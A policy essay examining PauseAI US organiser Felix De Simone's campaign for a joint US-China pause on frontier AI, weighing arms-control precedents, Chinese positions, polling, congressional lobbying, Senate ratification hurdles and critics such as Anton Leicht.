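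The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was stricter. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and destroyed almost 2,700 of them. Inspectors could monitor former missile factories for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes X-raying the vehicles that came out. The treaty is good evidence that enemies will accept intrusive inspections. But it was easier to verify than a pause would be, because a single banned missile proved cheating. Under a pause, the chips would remain, and inspectors would have to check how people used them.

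China joined neither treaty. It tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, fourteen months after the signing of the test ban, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. The missile treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials had also complained that the treaty left China free to build as many such missiles as it liked. Three decades is a fairly long time for an arms treaty to last, and might be long enough for a pause too. But De Simone wants a treaty that includes China, and his examples are of deals between Washington and Moscow.

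He also cites nuclear non-proliferation agreements in his comments. The main one, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is a better precedent in one respect, because China joined it in 1992. The Washington Free Beacon, in *The Perils of Pausing AI*, points out that there were five recognised nuclear powers when countries ratified the treaty and that four more have since acquired the bomb. It credits American protection of allies, more than the treaty, with stopping others. Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that the treaty probably kept the number lower than it would have been. Four new nuclear powers in over half a century isn't a bad record for a weapons treaty, but a similar record for superintelligence would be terrible if De Simone is right that a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone.

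The Free Beacon also argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools when cyberattacks are already common. A pause would let countries keep the tools they have, so this objection is weaker against De Simone's proposal than against giving up AI altogether. But defenders would have to do without stronger models, while attackers could keep improving their use of models that anyone can download. The article ends with a charge of "unilateral disarmament" against a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop the construction of new AI computing capacity in the United States. That charge doesn't apply to a treaty that also binds China.

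### What China has said

Chinese leaders talk about losing control of AI. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control (State Council of China, 2026). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Stanford analysts considered his explicit reference to "loss of control" new and thought it probably meant AI systems running amok. They also warned that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory sounds closer to De Simone. According to China Daily, he wrote on the internet regulator's website that China's AI safety framework is meant to protect, among other things, humanity's long-term survival.

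None of this means that China supports a pause. In the same speech, Xi encouraged open-source AI, which makes a pause harder to enforce because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. He also objected to the "overstretching" of national security concerns, and Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, connect this objection to American limits on sharing technology. MIRI's draft presumes that sales of AI chips between members will be approved. That might attract Beijing, but it would be hard to persuade Scott to accept it, since he told the hearing that the door to China "must be slammed shut".

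The US and Chinese governments have at least started talking. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the name lends De Simone less support than it seems to, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI in general and the Chinese statement just says "AI" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), though neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither agreement limits training, but both resemble the confidence-building steps MIRI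 would start with.

China might fail to enforce a treaty even if it signed sincerely. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an analysis of how an AI treaty might fail in China, warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or power to enforce national law, let alone a treaty. It also finds a hopeful precedent at China's civil nuclear sites, where international inspectors already work alongside Chinese agencies.

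### Who stops first?

The small American lead helps explain why De Simone asks for a joint pause. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, in a passage reposted by StanislavKrym (*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Unreleased models could make the true gap larger or smaller.

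The same passage announces that Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. This is the nearest thing so far to a unilateral pause at the frontier, though other research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A company that delays one training run but keeps improving its methods recovers most of the lost time.

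Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would rather slow down, coordinate with China on safety and keep the export controls. Lifland doubts that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, because he thinks that would take many years and the American lead is much shorter than that.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, also by the AI Futures Project, proposes a "verified slowdown", a deal under which companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but slowly and in the open. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that the companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*). This might appeal to China more than a freeze that left it permanently in second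 place. Openness would also make honest companies easier to check, but it could give better training methods to anyone running a secret project. The AI Futures Project knows that the politics are difficult, and Kokotajlo said it was worth recommending a good plan even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

Lifland goes further than De Simone on what the United States should do first. He wants it to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it's serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. In the toy calculation, China always does better by racing unless it believes the U.S. pause is real, in which case racing is better only if control is almost certain. The United States would have a few months to find out whether Chinese leaders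 saw the choice that way.

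## Can public support turn into a treaty?

Someone has to persuade an American president to negotiate a pause with China, and De Simone thinks ordinary voters can. He believes that the public is already alarmed but few members of Congress have heard the case for a halt, and that constituents can change this by showing up and asking for one. In his 2025 notice, he wrote that grassroots pressure on lawmakers "will play a pivotal role".

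The Capitol speech gives one reason to think such pressure could work. De Simone argues that the AI lobby wouldn't be spending millions of dollars to crush regulation if superhuman AI were inevitable. This is a good answer to fatalism, but companies also fight rules that would merely cost them money. The spending therefore suggests that Congress could regulate AI companies, not that it could get a treaty.

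### What Americans want

De Simone cites no polls in the speech or in his 2024 comments. PauseAI US did appeal to polls at PauseCon DC, where its talking points for volunteers included the claim that support for a ban is widespread. Whether that's true depends a lot on the poll question.

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. The share was 63% in February 2026 (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In September it was 64% of adults and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, for the polling centre AP-NORC, 2026). But people can hold that view because they worry about jobs or electricity bills, and it doesn't mean they support a halt. Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

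Pollsters who ask about waiting or pausing get similar numbers. Two examples are the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. In a third poll, reported by Common Dreams, the polling firm Data for Progress asked about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

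| Poll | Sample | Question, in paraphrase | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
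| Verasight, 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Some experts propose a temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations. Support or oppose? | 67% in favour, 16% against |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |

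The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk and explained terms such as "superhuman AI" to respondents before asking about them. Verasight's question credits the idea to "some experts" and gives no argument against it. The pause in that question would end once stronger regulations were in place, which could happen long before anybody knew how to make superintelligence safe. Data for Progress combined a pause and a ban in one proposal, so its result doesn't show which of the two voters liked.

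The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and concluded in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) that most of them want safe deployment rather than an outright ban. Its online summary, *The AI Safety Majority*, reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but preferred a temporary ban to no rules at all by 63% to 17%. So De Simone could fairly say that most Americans prefer a pause to an unregulated race, but not that they prefer it to strict regulation. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since a safety standard that no company can meet amounts to a pause.

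None of these figures measures support for a treaty with China, and the nearest evidence is indirect. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. Slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China. The race seems to worry Washington more than the public, which helps De Simone's case, but people who care little about beating China may still not trust it to keep a deal.

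A bigger problem for De Simone is that few people vote on this issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument (2026), conducted in late May and early June, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves only about 2% who did both. A member of Congress who ignores that 2% risks very little. The poll came before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, and that share may be higher now. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI, but Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

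Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. Labow found that 23% trust the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither to do a good job. That's a reasonable argument for lobbying both parties, as De Simone does.

### Sixteen offices

By November 2024, about three months after he moved to Washington, De Simone had spoken to 16 congressional offices. He chose members of both parties and focused on relevant committees, such as Senate Commerce and House Science. He planned to reach more than 50 other offices within six months, for a total of about one in eight. He also planned to hold briefings for dozens of staff on extinction risk, pausing and international coordination. Neither his 2025 notice nor his 2026 speech gives a later count.

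He called the work "low-hanging fruit". Many offices hadn't heard of loss of control or extinction risk until he raised them. He found them more receptive to these scenarios than one might expect, and "even occasionally" to a pause. "Occasionally" is a candid qualifier, since the comment was meant to help raise money. But he names no office and reports no commitment, and congressional staff may have seemed receptive because being polite to visitors is part of their job.

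The forum user who questioned De Simone thought PauseAI US clearly added something by protesting for a pause, since no other organised group was doing so in the United States. The user questioned whether its work with policymakers added anything, because several groups were already talking to them about AI risk. De Simone pointed to his group's focus on a treaty. Elmore added that its authority came from grassroots support, not prestige or money. She also said its blunter demands would make those of more cautious groups look reasonable, which social movement scholars call the radical flank effect.

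De Simone also argued that if his side stayed away, Congress would hear only from people who wanted to race China. The worry was realistic, because that same month a bipartisan commission that advises Congress on China recommended building AI as capable as people through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

De Simone's claim that Congress has barely heard the case is now out of date. ControlAI, a separate group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Offices that have heard the argument and still do nothing are harder to move to action than offices that haven't heard it. They need a different kind of pressure, which the volunteers can provide.

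### PauseCon DC

*PauseCon US* (De Simone, 2026) invited people to Washington from 11 to 14 April to learn grassroots lobbying and then try it on their own representatives. Dozens of volunteers from 18 states did so. The most detailed account comes from a staff member at MIRI, the group behind the draft treaty, who attended in a personal capacity. He had worked on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for stopping superintelligence, so he was sympathetic to the event, but he was unusually frank about what he couldn't tell.

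Volunteers first asked each office to support a global treaty halting frontier AI and to speak publicly about the risk of extinction. As a compromise, they could ask the office to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a domestic bill. They also asked members of the foreign affairs committees to hold a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty.

De Simone arranged meetings for at least sixty people, and the attendee thought he did it very well. Most of the meetings were with staff. Representative Veronica Escobar of Texas was due to attend one in person, but because of a vote she could only stop by to say hello. In that meeting the attendee explained the dangers of AI and De Simone covered the policy, which the attendee thought worked better than either of them doing both. Senator Cory Booker's office had nobody free, so the visitors collected contact details. Some volunteers from New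 Jersey came away with a possible lead on two more offices. The attendee thought the group had made progress but found it hard to say how much. He did not report that any member of Congress changed position because of a meeting.

The attendee didn't see the Capitol protest attract much outside attention, and valued it mainly for making participants feel part of something. The timing was also unlucky, because two days later Fortune (2026) profiled PauseAI and a separate group, Stop AI, as facing questions after an attack on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. PauseAI US had told its volunteers to be nonviolent and to follow the law strictly.

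One organiser described running a petition table where passers-by asked whether the group was for or against AI, and many signed as soon as they heard "anti-AI". This is a good way to collect signatures, but it is very little evidence of what the signers would accept in a treaty.

### Sixty-seven senators

Connor Leahy, who leads ControlAI's work in the United States, advised volunteers at the conference to say "multilateral agreement" instead of "treaty", because a treaty has to go through the Senate. The attendee thought this advice was meant for think-tank experts more than for constituents, and pointed out that "treaty" is short enough to fit on a sign.

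Leahy's point matters more once negotiations begin. Under the Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present vote for it, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. The Senate easily approved both of De Simone's main Cold War examples, the test ban by 80 to 19 in 1963 and the missile treaty by 93 to 5 in 1988. But in 1999 it voted 48 to 51 against a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, which the United States has never ratified.

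Congress can also approve some international agreements by joint resolution, as it did in 1972 for an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles. A joint resolution needs only a majority in each chamber, although senators can often use delaying tactics to raise the Senate requirement to 60 votes. A president can make some agreements alone, but the next president can leave them just as easily, which would be a serious weakness in a pause meant to last many years.

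Every route to a treaty requires the president to negotiate first. De Simone's volunteers are lobbying Congress, which can hold hearings and pass resolutions but can't negotiate with Beijing. At best, its members can press the president to do so. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage.

### Could the campaign backfire?

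Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause. He was responding to pause advocates in general, a week after Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill to stop data-centre construction. He thinks the world has been lucky in how AI has developed so far, because progress needs huge, visible data centres, several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He doesn't want to give up these conditions for unknown ones.

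Leicht's political argument is stronger. Support for a pause comes from the populist left and the populist right, and ideas that unite only those two groups rarely pass. The coalition's members also want different things, and more people worry about jobs and big technology companies than about extinction. If the coalition ever nears a majority, Leicht expects it to pass a domestic moratorium, which is easier to achieve before an election, and leave the treaty for later. Development would then move abroad, beyond the reach of American law, and safety advocates would have helped pass a version of the pause that they consider dangerous.

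Leicht also rejects the radical flank defence. It works only if there are moderates who want a milder version of what the radicals want, and he sees none. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the data-centre bill within hours.

De Simone could reply that he has only ever asked for a joint pause. That doesn't fully answer Leicht's objection that campaigners don't control what Congress does with their support. A better reply would be to campaign for a law that takes effect only when China accepts equivalent limits, so that Congress couldn't pass the easier, domestic limits first. De Simone doesn't propose this. Leicht also warns that a single country outside the treaty could become a haven for AI development. De Simone could reply that if democracies control most of the chip supply chain, as Leicht assumes, they could make it very hard for such a country to get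 the chips.

Moderates have also become more common. Ortutay and Sanders write that even leaders of frontier AI companies now want a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Pause campaigners may not deserve much credit for this, since the companies' own employees were raising the alarm.

Leicht's alternative is to start with transparency rules and whistleblower protection, then build a market for independent audits, and finally pass narrow laws to fix the problems auditors find. This seems clearly better than a badly designed moratorium if there are many years to work with. But the narrow laws may come too late if De Simone is right about the danger and there are only a few years.

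### The quarrel with PauseAI

De Simone's side has also struggled to stay united. When PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership in 2026, it argued that attacks on people's character conflict with its commitment to nonviolence. It said campaigners should condemn harmful actions and leave people room to change their minds, and that vilifying opponents wouldn't get them to negotiate. Elmore disagrees. She has written that it is wrong to work for the AI companies or defend them, and she thinks polite criticism is too easy to ignore.

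Several readers of the announcement thought PauseAI had overreached. They argued that judging someone's character isn't violence and that people's actions are good evidence of their character. Others said Elmore's manner had put them off joining any group with "PauseAI" in its name. Both complaints can be right, but the second is the one that matters for a campaign that depends on volunteers.

Elmore made these statements, not De Simone. In his speech, De Simone calls talk of inevitability "a coward's retort" but names no opponent. The attendee reports that at PauseCon the lobbying workshop taught polite, professional conversation, although Elmore's talk recommended "moralizing, confrontational advocacy".

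### What Congress has on the table

The bill closest to De Simone's demand is Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Data for Progress asked about. It would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill's ban is broader than De Simone's. It covers any system that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, or could easily be modified to, which might include some existing models. The pause is weaker, because it ends when an agency has rules in place, whether or not anyone knows how to make superintelligence safe. The bill also reverses his order, since American companies would have to stop at once, while seeking international agreements would be a policy goal with no deadline. It relies on export controls,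 which China resents. The bill looks a lot like the domestic-first measure that Leicht predicted.

Casar's reasons are also broader than De Simone's. He told Wright (2026), in *America Hates AI. Why Aren't Democrats Doing Anything About It?*, that the most pressing risks are "mass unemployment, mass surveillance, and mass destruction". Both sponsors are progressives, but 63% of Republican voters in the Data for Progress poll supported the proposal.

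Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal are sponsoring the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a federal programme to test the most advanced systems and bar companies from deploying them unless they took part. It includes neither a pause nor a treaty. Some people at PauseCon considered it solid regulation, while others thought it was mainly a way to send a message. By April 2026 it had been stuck in the Senate Commerce Committee for months.

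Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.
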